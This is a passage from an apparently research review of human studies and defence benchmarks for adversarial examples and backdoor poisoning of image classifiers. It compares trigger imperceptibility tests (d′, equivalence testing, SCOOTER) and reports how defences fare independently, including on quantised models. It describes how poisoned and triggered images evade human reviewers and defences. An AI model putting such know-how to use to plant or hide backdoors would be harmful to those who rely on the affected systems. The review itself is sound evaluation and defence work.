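The estimates for people assume that they would correctly label all 7,371 images that the model got right, though they were never shown those images. The estimate of 90.46% implies that they correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 images they did see. If they would have mislabelled some of the others, their real accuracy would be lower. Bartoldson and colleagues separately predicted, from the way accuracy rose with model size and training data, that models would level off at about 90%. This agrees with the human estimate, though the assumption behind that estimate is untested.

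The study used only three people, all from the research team, so they knew what the experiment was about. GPT-4 is also an odd choice for a study of human perception, since it gave the original label for only 44% of the images. But under the study's rule, an extra correct answer can only help an image count as valid, so leaving out GPT-4's answers and keeping the rest of the rule would have raised the number of invalid images or left it the same.

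Tramèr and colleagues counted an image only if people agreed on a new label, while Bartoldson and colleagues' figure of 727 also includes images that people could not make out, so the two are not directly comparable. The roughly 280 images that misled people are a closer match, and they make up under 3% of the test set. The usual limit therefore preserves the label for most photographs. But a benchmark that treats every answer other than the original label as a mistake will penalise a model for some answers that people also give.

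The model under attack also matters. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier findings that images computed to fool a robust network are more likely to fool people too. Attacks on an ordinary network may produce fewer invalid images at the same limit.

### What people see at a glance

People who have time to look at an altered image usually label it correctly, but the alteration might still influence them in ways an ordinary labelling test misses. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) looked for such an influence by limiting how long people saw each image. Thirty-eight participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random black-and-white patterns, and pressed one of two buttons to label it. Depending on the session, the choices were cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or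 cabbage.

The researchers could not inspect the workings of a human brain, so they computed each alteration to fool ten networks at once. They also blurred the networks' input to imitate the eye, which sees less detail away from the centre of view. The alterations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels, enough for people to notice.

Any visible noise could cause mistakes at this speed, so as a control the researchers turned each alteration upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept the amount and texture of the noise almost the same but made it nearly harmless to networks. Most participants were less accurate with the upright alteration than with the upside-down one: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for the vegetables.

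In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels. They might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog", for example, with "cat" and "dog" as the options. In all three groups, people chose the class the image had been altered towards more than half the time. This is better evidence of a specific influence, since general damage to the picture would not favour "dog" over "cat".

When there was no time limit, the alterations generally did not change what people said the picture showed. Elsayed and colleagues therefore describe the alterations as preserving the class, even though they were visible.

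Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether much smaller changes could influence people with unlimited viewing time. Their first experiment showed images briefly and had the same numbers of participants as Elsayed and colleagues' study, so it is probably a new analysis of the same data. The later experiments, with nearly 400 people each, showed two altered copies of a photograph side by side until the participant chose one.

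In the most informative of these experiments, the two copies might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to choose the more cat-like omelette in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. People might prefer or avoid a copy because it was blurrier or more distorted, but that would not make their choice depend on the question. Their choices did depend on it, in the direction the networks predicted.

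The effect was reliable even when no pixel value changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, but it was tiny. People chose in line with the alteration 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that was not used to compute the alterations did so 85.3% of the time. When people labelled single pictures instead of comparing two, they made relatively few errors even with changes of 16 levels.

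An alteration can therefore influence people's judgements and still preserve the label. With larger changes, it is harder to tell whether the alteration influenced people's judgements or just damaged the image. In a version of the cat and dog test with no time limit and changes of 32 levels, people made errors on 13.5% of the altered images and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that these alterations may simply have hidden details that people needed.

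### How the answer options affect the result

When people choose from a list of labels, the options can lead them to pick the same label as a machine even if they don't see that object in the image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can anticipate the labels machines give to images designed to fool the machines, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much this shows. In its experiments, agreement with the machines was weak and varied between people and images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. With better controls, agreement fell to nearly chance level.

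The same problem affects tests of label preservation. A rater who sees a brown blur and ten possible labels can rule out "ship" and "aeroplane" and may guess "deer" correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues did not accept a single unsure answer as proof that an image was valid, because they observed that people with low confidence were often right anyway. An option such as "cannot tell" would catch some of these cases. Raters in the 2015 study had a similar option, because they first answered whether the image was a digit at all.

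### Do clean-label poisoned images keep their labels?

Turner and colleagues judged by eye whether their clean-label images still matched their labels, and found that larger alterations made the labels less plausible. They report no test with outside raters. Someone who already knows that a picture is supposed to show a bird may find it easier to see one.

Most of Turner and colleagues' poisoned images probably keep their labels, but a few may not, so there is some reason to want an independent check. Turner and colleagues computed their adversarial perturbations on networks trained to resist such changes, partly because large perturbations from these networks tend to resemble another class. Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images came from a network trained in the same general way. The perturbations are also similar in size. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives an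 L2 distance of about 443, and Turner and colleagues' limit was 300.

Some later papers include human studies that don't test which label people give an altered image. Xiang and colleagues, for example, asked 20 people to find the poisoned image among five, which tests whether they notice the alteration.

A study in *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), the paper that introduced Meta-Sift, comes closer to answering this question. The researchers built 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 10% of each set, using a different attack for each. They hired 48 experts from three data-labelling companies and gave each set to three of them. The experts saw every image with its label and decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

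| What the attacker changed | Attacks | Poisoned images that experts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Label and image | 10 | 10.8% |
| Image only | 5 | Over 86% |

The last row includes clean-label backdoors. Experts passed 86% of these images, which the study presents as a failure of human inspection. It is one, since someone who flagged a tenth of the images at random would have passed 90%. But the result is also good evidence that the altered images still matched their labels. To pass an image, an expert had to accept both the picture and its label, so the labels looked right for at least 86% of the images.

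The other 14% or so are harder to interpret. An expert could have flagged an image because the label looked wrong or because the picture looked tampered with, and the answers do not show which. Experts also flagged 9.13% of clean images, so much of the 14% may be ordinary error. Showing the label alongside the picture makes the test easier to pass than asking people to choose a label.

Research on text shows how to test whether people label altered examples correctly and, separately, whether they notice the alteration. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) describes clean-label backdoors that rewrite sentences in a particular style. Annotators first labelled the sentiment of the altered texts, which showed whether each attack really was clean-label. In a later task, they looked for altered texts among normal ones. The researchers compared both results with those for clean text.

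A similar test for images would take little work, because these attacks use so few poisoned images. Five raters could each label all 75 poisoned images from one of Turner and colleagues' attacks, along with 75 clean ones, for a total of 750 labels.

Triggered images also need a label test, because the attack success rate is only valid if they still show something other than the target class. That is a safe assumption for a small sticker but less certain for Narcissus, whose trigger exaggerates features of the target class and can change pixel values by up to 48 levels at test time. Sharif and colleagues misled most of their participants with changes about half that size, but they tailored each change to its image, while Narcissus adds the same pattern to every image. If people also saw the target class in some triggered images, the model would not be making a mistake by giving them that label,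 and the attack success rate would be too high.

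## Can people tell that an image has been altered?

People can label a warped stop sign correctly whether or not they notice the warp, so researchers ask them about the alteration itself. The results are hard to compare because the tests differ. Someone who sees no difference and is guessing would be wrong half the time in one kind of test and four times out of five in another.

### Four kinds of test

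| Test | Task | What a person who sees no difference would do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Say whether a single image is altered | Flag altered and clean images equally often |
| One of two | Pick the altered image from a pair | Be wrong 50% of the time |
| One of five | Pick the altered image from a group | Be wrong 80% of the time |
| Rating | Rate how real or altered a single image looks | Give both kinds the same average rating |

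Most of these studies report a fooling rate, the share of judgements that are wrong. In a yes-or-no test, the fooling rate on altered images alone has no fixed chance level. People who see no difference might miss 90% of the altered images if they rarely suspect anything, but only 30% if they are more suspicious.

The tests also measure different kinds of imperceptibility. In *AUV-Fusion* (2025), which attacks systems that recommend products partly from their photographs, 100 volunteers saw 50 pairs of images, each an original and its altered version. This tests whether people can tell the two apart. Showing single images comes closer to testing whether an alteration arouses suspicion, but it isn't a full test, because the participants already know that some of the images are altered.

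### WaNet's test on road signs

Nguyen and Tran chose 25 road signs at random and made five triggered versions of each, one with WaNet, their warping attack, and one with each of four older attacks. For each attack, they taught 40 people how it worked and what to look for, then asked them whether each of the 25 clean and 25 triggered signs was genuine. This gave 2,000 answers per attack.

The participants flagged 61.4% of the warped signs but only 17.4% of the clean ones, so they could often tell the two apart. This makes it hard to accept Nguyen and Tran's conclusion that people cannot detect their triggered images. They describe the share of warped signs that participants missed, 38.6%, as "not far away" from the 50% they would expect from guessing.

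Psychologists combine the two figures in a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"). Suppose that each image gives a person an impression of how altered it looks. The impressions from clean images form one bell curve and those from altered images form another, further along the scale. The person flags an image if the impression is above some threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

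d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of altered images that the person flags and F is the share of clean ones. The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A more suspicious person has a lower threshold, which raises both H and F but leaves d′ the same. A person who cannot see the alteration has a d′ of 0.

For WaNet, H is 61.4% and F is 17.4%:

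d′ = 0.29 − (−0.94) ≈ 1.2

The d′ values in the table are approximate calculations made here from the published fooling rates. Nguyen and Tran do not report them.

| Attack | Triggered signs missed | Clean signs flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 2.9 |
| Reflection (Refool) | 2.3% | 13.1% | 3.1 |
| Blended picture | 1.4% | 10.1% | 3.5 |
| Stripes (SIG) | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3.9 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 38.6% | 17.4% | 1.2 |

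WaNet's trigger was much harder to see than the others, but it was not imperceptible. The differences among the four older attacks are less certain, because a few answers can change d′ a lot when the rates are close to zero. The calculation also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, and pooling 40 people with different thresholds tends to make d′ slightly too low.

Warping may be especially easy to notice on road signs. Nguyen and Tran pick out two warped signs that were among the most often detected. In these, a circular sign was not entirely round and a straight edge was slightly curved. A bent edge is probably harder to notice on a dog or a tree.

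Training participants matters most for Refool, whose reflections are meant to look like those in real glass. Participants who knew to look for reflections found nearly all of them. This shows that the reflections are visible, but not that an untrained person would find them suspicious.

Even with a d′ of 1.2, people would not be a practical defence if triggers are rare, because a reviewer with the same error rates would wrongly flag about 174,000 of every million clean images.

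### When half the altered images get through

A fooling rate of 50% on triggered images sounds like guessing, but people are guessing only if they flag half the clean images too. In each of these invented cases, people miss half the triggered images:

| Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 16% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2% | 2.1 |

In the last case, people flag an image only when they are confident, and they are nearly always right. They do far better than chance, even though the fooling rate on triggered images is the same as in the first case.

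In a study in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people judged single images as original or modified, using 50 clean images and 50 from each of four adversarial attacks. They called 91.5% of the clean images original, but only 57.0% of the images from one attack, DiffAttack. That 57.0% fooling rate is higher than guessing would give, but the gap between the two rates shows that people could partly tell the altered images from the clean ones. Their d′, which measures this ability, was about 1.2, the same as for WaNet, even though DiffAttack's fooling rate was 18 points higher. The paper describes the study as small-scale and treats it only as a rough indication.

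Wang and colleagues used WaNet's procedure to test BppAttack, which reduces the number of shades in an image. Their 40 participants, also trained beforehand, were wrong about half the time on both triggered and clean road signs. This gives a d′ of about 0, which is much better evidence that they couldn't tell the two apart than a 50% error rate on triggered signs alone. Answering at random would produce the same result, but older attacks fooled participants less often in the same study, which suggests that people were trying.

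### Picking the altered image from a group

With some assumptions, researchers can also use d′ to compare different kinds of test. The table shows how often a person would be right if half the images in the yes-or-no test were altered and the person had no bias towards either answer.

| Sensitivity | Yes or no | One of two | One of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 0 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| d′ = 1.2, as for WaNet | 73% | 80% | 56% |
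| d′ = 2.9, as for a patch | 93% | 98% | 94% |

An advantage of testing people with groups of five images is that suspicious and trusting people make the same number of choices. Xiang and colleagues used this test in February 2026 on InvLBA, their clean-label attack on generated training images. They told 20 participants about the typical signs of a trigger, then asked them to find the one poisoned image in each group. There were 200 groups for each of three image collections. The fooling rates were 80.78% for small CIFAR-10 pictures, 80.43% for ImageNet photographs and 79.45% for cars. Guessing would give 80%. If people had been as sensitive to this trigger as they were to WaNet's, the fooling rate would have been about 44%.

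These results are strong evidence that the participants could not find the poisoned images. However, they may not apply to triggers in ordinary photographs, because the poisoned images came from a diffusion model, and Xiang and colleagues note that the flaws in generated images make triggers harder to identify.

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tested an adversarial patch that is meant to be invisible, though it covers 14% of the image. Their method places the patch where the picture has plenty of texture and the classifier is easy to influence, then changes the brightness of the pixels without changing their basic colour. They showed 28 people with a background in machine learning 20 pairs of clean and altered images, ten with this patch and ten with a patch from an older method. Participants could answer that the left image was altered, the right one was, both looked clean or both looked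 altered. Because they could decline to choose one image, the test had no fixed chance level. They identified the altered image in 4.2% of the pairs with the new patch and 94.5% of those with the older one.

The 4.2% shows that people seldom saw enough to choose an image. It does not show how well they would have done if forced to choose, when guessing alone would make them right half the time. With 280 answers for each method, 4.2% is about 12 correct answers. If people also picked the clean image about 12 times, they were probably guessing, but if they almost never picked it, a few of the patches were visible. The ten obvious patches may also have made the subtle ones look clean by comparison.

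Dutta and Zhang's method fits each patch to its image. A backdoor attacker who uses one fixed patch cannot do this, so the result is poor evidence that a fixed patch could be hidden equally well.

### How large a change do people notice?

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested how detection depends on the size of the change. They recruited 330 people online, who each judged 50 bird photographs as altered or unaltered. The photographs showed ten birds, each in five versions: the original and four adversarial examples with changes of up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels out of 255. Participants saw examples of the smallest and largest changes before they started.

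Participants almost always missed the smallest changes, but they flagged the image more than half the time at 4 levels and more than 80% of the time at 8 levels. The misses show that they weren't simply flagging every image, which would have been right 80% of the time because four-fifths of the images were altered. Seeing each bird five times may have helped them, since they could compare the versions from memory.

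Other studies found lower rates at the same limit of 8 levels. In Laidlaw and colleagues' test, people who saw each picture for one second noticed a difference in 39% of pairs. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) adds noise to photographs of faces to keep image generators from learning to imitate them. Volunteers identified the altered image 60.8% of the time at 8 levels and did no better than chance at 4. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which attacks models that process both images and text, people flagged 42% of altered images at 16 levels and 27.4% at 8.

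Some of this spread comes from the tests. For example, flagging 27.4% of the altered images would mean a d′ of 0 if people also flagged 27.4% of the clean images, and about 1 if they flagged 5%. The paper mentions that people made more mistakes on clean images at the lower limit, which suggests that they were less sure. The noise pattern, picture size and viewing time probably matter too. A limit of 8 levels therefore doesn't guarantee that people will overlook a change.

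A second test in the same paper cannot show whether any attack is invisible. Ten people saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, and had to select the 20 that looked most altered. The researchers told them that half the images were altered, although all of them were. People selected 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. These rates have to average 50% because everyone had to select half the images. The test ranks the attacks by how altered their images look, but an attack could score 30% even if every alteration were obvious.

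The bird study suggests that people who knew what to look for would probably notice a backdoor trigger like the one in Narcissus, which changes pixel values by up to 16 levels in training. But Narcissus adds a different kind of pattern, and its CIFAR-10 images are much smaller than the bird photographs. Zeng and colleagues' data-labelling experts accepted most of the altered CIFAR-10 images that had correct labels.

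### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Finding no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of altered and clean images does not show that people cannot tell them apart. An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference and rejects that assumption only if it would make the data very unlikely. A study with few participants will often fail to reject it even if the difference is large, so researchers could make almost any attack look imperceptible by testing it on fewer people.

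An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is too large to ignore. The researcher first chooses a margin, such as 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) then asks two questions:

1. Do the data rule out that clean images score at least 0.2 points higher than altered ones?
2. Do they rule out that altered images score at least 0.2 points higher than clean ones?

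The researcher can call the two kinds of image equivalent only if the answer to both is yes. At the usual 5% significance level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. In these invented studies, a positive difference means that people rated clean images as more real:

| Study | Difference | 90% confidence interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
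|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few participants | 0.30 | −0.20 to 0.80 | No | No |
| Many participants | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.10 | No | Yes |
| Very many participants | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes | Yes |

The first two studies find no significant difference, but only the second is evidence that people cannot see the alteration. In the third, people can tell the images apart very slightly, but less well than the researcher had decided would matter.

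In *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), 127 people rated how altered single images looked, with changes of up to about 13 levels. Images altered by one attack, SimBA-DCT, received a spread of scores very similar to that of the originals. Whether the two spreads are close enough depends on a margin that the researchers should choose before they see the scores.

Xiang and colleagues call their fooling rate "statistically indistinguishable from random guessing" without reporting an equivalence test, though their data would probably pass one. The published percentages match whole numbers of answers out of 4,000, which suggests that all 20 people judged all 200 groups in each collection. If the answers were independent, the 90% confidence interval for how often people found the poisoned image would be 19.5% to 21.6% for the cars, and the intervals for all three collections would lie within 18%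 to 22%. An accuracy of 22% corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.1. The true intervals are somewhat wider because the same people judged the same groups.

### SCOOTER

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard procedure for human studies, built around an equivalence test. Its authors used the procedure on six adversarial attacks that have no norm bound on pixel changes. Three change an image's colours, and three use diffusion models to change its content or texture. The final results come from 346 people, with a separate group for each attack.

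Participants had to say in advance that they were fluent in English and not colour-blind. They then went through four stages:

1. **Colour vision.** They identified digits in five test images, with no mistakes allowed.
2. **Comprehension.** They read an explanation of how images can be altered, then picked the altered image in at least five of six pairs. The researchers had edited these images by hand, so the pairs did not give away how any attack looked.
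3. **Rating.** They rated 106 images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty were ordinary photographs, 50 came from one attack, and six checked whether the participant was paying attention.
4. **Exclusion.** The researchers dropped anyone who failed at least two of the six checks. Three were badly corrupted photographs, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer.

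For the first attack, 74 of the 128 people invited remained at the end. Strict screening could favour people who are unusually good at spotting alterations, but this seems to have had little effect. For one attack, including seven more people who had got only four of the six pairs right changed the average rating of altered images from −1.67 to −1.65.

Fazlija and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 points after repeatedly drawing groups of 50 participants from the first three experiments. The average rating of real photographs varied by up to about that much from one group to another. All six attacks failed by a wide margin:

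| Attack | Type | Real photographs | Altered images | Difference | Attempts that fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 8.1% |
| ACA | Diffusion | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 42.8% |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 14.2% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 45.2% |
| cAdv | Colour | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 30.8% |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 92.2% |

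Even for AdvPP, the difference was more than five times the margin, so the exact margin hardly matters. The researchers later tested a seventh attack on another 50 people. It failed with a difference of 1.01 and fooled the classifier in only 3.6% of attempts.

The ratings of real photographs also depended on which altered images people saw alongside them. Participants in the AdvPP and ACA experiments trusted the real photographs less than participants in the other experiments did, and took about 23 minutes rather than 18 or 19. Similarly, in WaNet's test, people flagged clean signs most often when the attack was the subtlest one. This is another reason to compare altered and clean images from the same session.

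An attack could pass this test even if some of its images were obviously altered. Suppose 5% of the altered images scored −2 where a real photograph would score +1, and the rest scored the same as real photographs. The average difference would be 0.15, which is inside the margin. An attacker who needs every image to go unnoticed would have to meet a stricter standard.

### Would backdoor triggers fail too?

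SCOOTER's results are only weak evidence about backdoor triggers. Fazlija and colleagues used a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, so small changes would rarely have fooled it. They observe that the alterations in their study look stronger than those in the sample images from the papers on the colour attacks. They suggest that either flattering samples were chosen for those papers or the attacks had to make larger changes to fool the robust classifier.

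The results for DiffAttack provide some support for the second explanation. Participants in the SCOOTER study rated its images as clearly modified, while the eight people in the *Latent Transfer Attack* study called 57% of them original. But the two studies also differ in other ways, including the question participants answered.

Fazlija and colleagues ran the same altered images through four ordinary classifiers to check whether the choice of classifier mattered. They found almost no relationship between how real an image looked and how many of the four it fooled, and concluded that the visibility of the alterations was not specific to the robust classifier. But all these images came from attacks on the robust classifier, so the check cannot show how visible the changes would have been if the attacks had targeted an ordinary classifier.

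In a backdoor attack, the classifier learns to respond to the trigger during training, so the attacker doesn't have to fool a finished classifier and can make the trigger as faint as the network is able to learn. This may be why people did so much worse on BppAttack's road signs than on any of the images in SCOOTER. Applying SCOOTER's procedure to triggered images would be a better test, and would cost only about £215 for 50 participants.

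### Can software replace the participants?

Fazlija and colleagues also gave the images to GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model from 2024, with much the same instructions as the participants received. Rating almost 3,000 images this way costs about $5. GPT-4o rated 95.8% of the real photographs positively and between 89% and 95% of the images from four attacks negatively. It did worse on the other two attacks, rating 61.4% of the ACA images and only 29.5% of the AdvPP images negatively. Newer models might do better.

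GPT-4o's result for AdvPP looks better when compared with its ratings of real photographs. It gave the AdvPP images an average of 0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, but it gave real photographs 1.81. The difference of 1.31 is close to the 1.11 for people. Ranking the six attacks by this difference gives the same order for GPT-4o and people, except that DiffAttack has the largest difference for GPT-4o. GPT-4o could therefore help researchers rule out obvious attacks before paying for a human study, as long as they also use it to rate real photographs.

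Automated quality measures were much less useful. Fazlija and colleagues used eight of them to rank the attacks, then combined the ranks into one score. Natural Color Fool, the attack people found most obvious, came first with 31 out of 40 points, while AdvPP got 17. Seven of the eight measures use features from a neural network to compare the altered images as a group with the originals. Recolouring leaves an object's shape in place, which may be why it had so little effect on these features.

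Measures that compare each altered image with its original did little better. The researchers tested 15 of them, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, against people's ratings of individual images, using a rank correlation that is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. For TOPIQ, the best measure overall, the correlation was 0.46 for SemanticAdv, 0.10 for AdvPP and slightly negative for cAdv.

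Laidlaw and colleagues found a much higher correlation for LPIPS, but they used averages for whole attacks, not individual images. Noise may explain some of the low correlations in SCOOTER, since many images had only two or three ratings. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because the AdvPP images had about ten ratings each and no measure had a correlation above 0.10 for them.

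## How well do defences hold up in independent tests, and does a trigger people cannot see defeat them?

Many results for defences come from the researchers who designed them, who also chose the attacks, datasets and settings. Independent tests put many defences through the same conditions. They also make it possible to check whether triggers people cannot see are harder to defend against, which is an assumption behind much of the work on invisible triggers.

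### What the defence papers tested

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers, mainly from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in a thousand classes. The attacks were also mostly old, with BadNets and blending the most common.

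About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). These figures include every such paper, however strong or weak the attack was. Only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

Only nine of the 183 papers reported anything about how stealthy the attacks were, so readers can't tell from the published results whether defences do worse against less visible triggers.

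### The same tests on three datasets

Abad and colleagues also compared 15 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using four network designs. The attacks were BadNets, blending, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, which adds the same adversarial pattern to every image. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.5% to 20%, and some runs had no attack. The 2,798 completed runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

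On MNIST, several defences did well. PDB, in which the defender plants a second backdoor, kept accuracy at about 99% and the average attack success rate below 10%. Results on the harder datasets were very different. The table shows averages at a poisoning rate of 1%.

| Defence | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: attack success | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
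| NAD | 64.5% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| PDB | 64.8% | 36.7% | Did not finish | – |
| I-BAU | 40.2% | 24.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Spectral Signatures | 57.9% | 63.5% | 16.0% | 84.6% |
| SCALE-UP | 63.2% | 62.4% | 19.6% | 84.7% |
| Meta-Sift | 12.3% | 22.7% | 70.8% | 0.2% |

Without a defence or an attack, the networks averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K.

I-BAU's attack success rate of 0.9% on ImageNet-1K is meaningless because the model it produced could hardly classify anything. NAD's accuracy was 0.1%, which is what a model would score if it gave every image the same label out of a thousand. Such a model has an attack success rate of 100% if that label is the attacker's target and 0% if it is not, which would explain NAD's average attack success rate of exactly 50%.

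Meta-Sift was the only defence that kept the attack success rate low and accuracy usable on ImageNet-1K, but this good result is narrow. On CIFAR-100, the same method left models with an accuracy of about 12%. The ImageNet-1K results also cover only BadNets, blending and WaNet, all with wrong labels. They do not show whether Meta-Sift can stop the clean-label attack Narcissus, which succeeded at most 1.7% of the time there even without a defence. A clean-label attack that worked would probably have been a harder test.

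Some of the other defences may be better than these figures suggest. PDB and two others did not finish within ten hours in some tests. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, and they acknowledge that this probably understated how well several of them work. But a real defender would have trouble choosing better settings, because without triggered images they cannot measure whether a change lowers the attack success rate.

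### Results by trigger and by network

On CIFAR-100, PDB and NAD cut the success rate of patches and similar added patterns to 1% or less, with accuracy between 60% and 70%. Narcissus was much harder to stop. Meta-Sift and one other method stopped it only by reducing accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace, which confines the backdoor to a small part of the network and then replaces that part, achieved the best compromise, with an attack success rate of about 22% and an accuracy of about 53%.

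Even an easy trigger could defeat a defence. BadNets still had a success rate of 93.8% against one method that clusters the training images. Results also depended on the network design. Trap and Replace reduced the average attack success rate to about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% on a vision transformer.

Abad and colleagues also poisoned ten models to test three methods, including Neural Cleanse, that search a finished model for a backdoor. These methods detected successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks but missed successful Narcissus attacks.

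When the researchers repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences, which limits how far a single published figure can be relied on. Defences also reduced accuracy when there was no attack. On clean CIFAR-100 data, average accuracy was 71.6% with PDB and 68.3% with NAD, compared with about 80% for undefended networks.

### Sixteen ways to repair a model

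In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) tested 16 methods of repairing finished models. They used eight attacks on CIFAR-10, road signs and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet. With four network designs and three poisoning rates, that made 288 attack scenarios. The defender had 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class, and the researchers repeated each test with ten random selections of those images. In total they ran 122,236 experiments.

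They also measured something that most papers on these methods leave out, which is whether a repaired model gives triggered images their correct labels. A repair could stop a model from reading a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit" and leave it reading the sign as "yield". The attack success rate would be zero, but the car would still not stop. Dunnett and colleagues' measure is

recovery gap = (accuracy before repair − accuracy on triggered images after repair) / accuracy before repair

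If a model is 93% accurate before the repair and labels 60% of triggered images correctly afterwards, the gap is (93 − 60) / 93, or about 35%. A perfect repair would have a gap of zero.

Most of the newer methods did not improve on two simple ones from 2018, Fine-Pruning and ordinary fine-tuning. No newer pruning method had a better overall median result than Fine-Pruning. Two methods designed to improve on adversarial neuron pruning did worse than the original.

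Only two methods, FT-SAM and SAU, clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning at stopping attacks. FT-SAM fine-tunes the model while disturbing its weights, with larger disturbances for larger weights. SAU searches for altered images that the original and the repaired model misclassify in the same way, then trains the model to classify them correctly. Both methods lost somewhat more accuracy on clean images than ordinary fine-tuning, and often failed to restore the correct labels.

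The number of clean images mattered most for methods based on fine-tuning, which lost much more accuracy when they had only two images per class. Pruning was less affected by the number of clean images.

### Where the two comparisons agree

Both groups found that a defence's results depend heavily on the attack, the dataset and the network, and both got poor results from I-BAU. NAD was one of the best methods in Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, which did not include ordinary fine-tuning. Dunnett and colleagues did test ordinary fine-tuning and found NAD only about as good, so the two findings are compatible.

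The studies appear to disagree more seriously about poisoning rates, but they tested different kinds of defence. Abad and colleagues report that defences get worse as the attacker poisons more of the data, while Dunnett and colleagues found little effect for most methods. The table shows Abad and colleagues' average attack success rates on CIFAR-100.

| Defence | 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
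| Spectral Signatures | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| SCALE-UP | 48.6% | 62.4% | 78.0% | 84.3% |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 24.6% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% |

The large increases are for methods that filter images. I-BAU and NAD, which repair models, did not get steadily worse. Dunnett and colleagues tested only repair methods, so the two studies agree where they overlap. NAD probably improves at 5% because the averages at the higher rates leave out Narcissus, which can poison at most 1% of CIFAR-100.

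Class size helps explain why Spectral Signatures did so badly. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. A dirty-label attack that poisons 1% of the 50,000 images adds another 500 to the target class, so half of that class is poisoned. At 20%, poisoned images outnumber clean ones by about 20 to 1. The filter removes images that are unusual for their class, and at that rate the unusual ones are clean. In CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, the same 1% rate leaves poisoned images a small minority of the target class.

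### Defences on compressed models

The tests described so far used full-precision models, which store each weight as a 32-bit number. Companies often quantise a model before using it, which means rounding its weights to a small set of values so that it needs less memory and runs faster. An 8-bit weight can take 256 values and a 4-bit weight only 16.

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, used CIFAR-10 and a set of road signs to test whether five defences could still detect a BadNets backdoor after quantisation. The detection rate fell from 20% at full precision to zero at 8 bits, while the attack success rate stayed above 99%. At 4 bits, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in the road-sign model but not in the CIFAR-10 model, and the attack still worked more than 90% of the time.

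The survival of the backdoor is a firmer finding than the fall in detection, because detection was low to begin with. Five defences on two datasets make ten tests, so a rate of 20% means two detections, both by Neural Cleanse. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures had little chance of detecting the backdoor, because they look for poisoned images in a training set and Pandey and Ye's procedure gave them only clean images.

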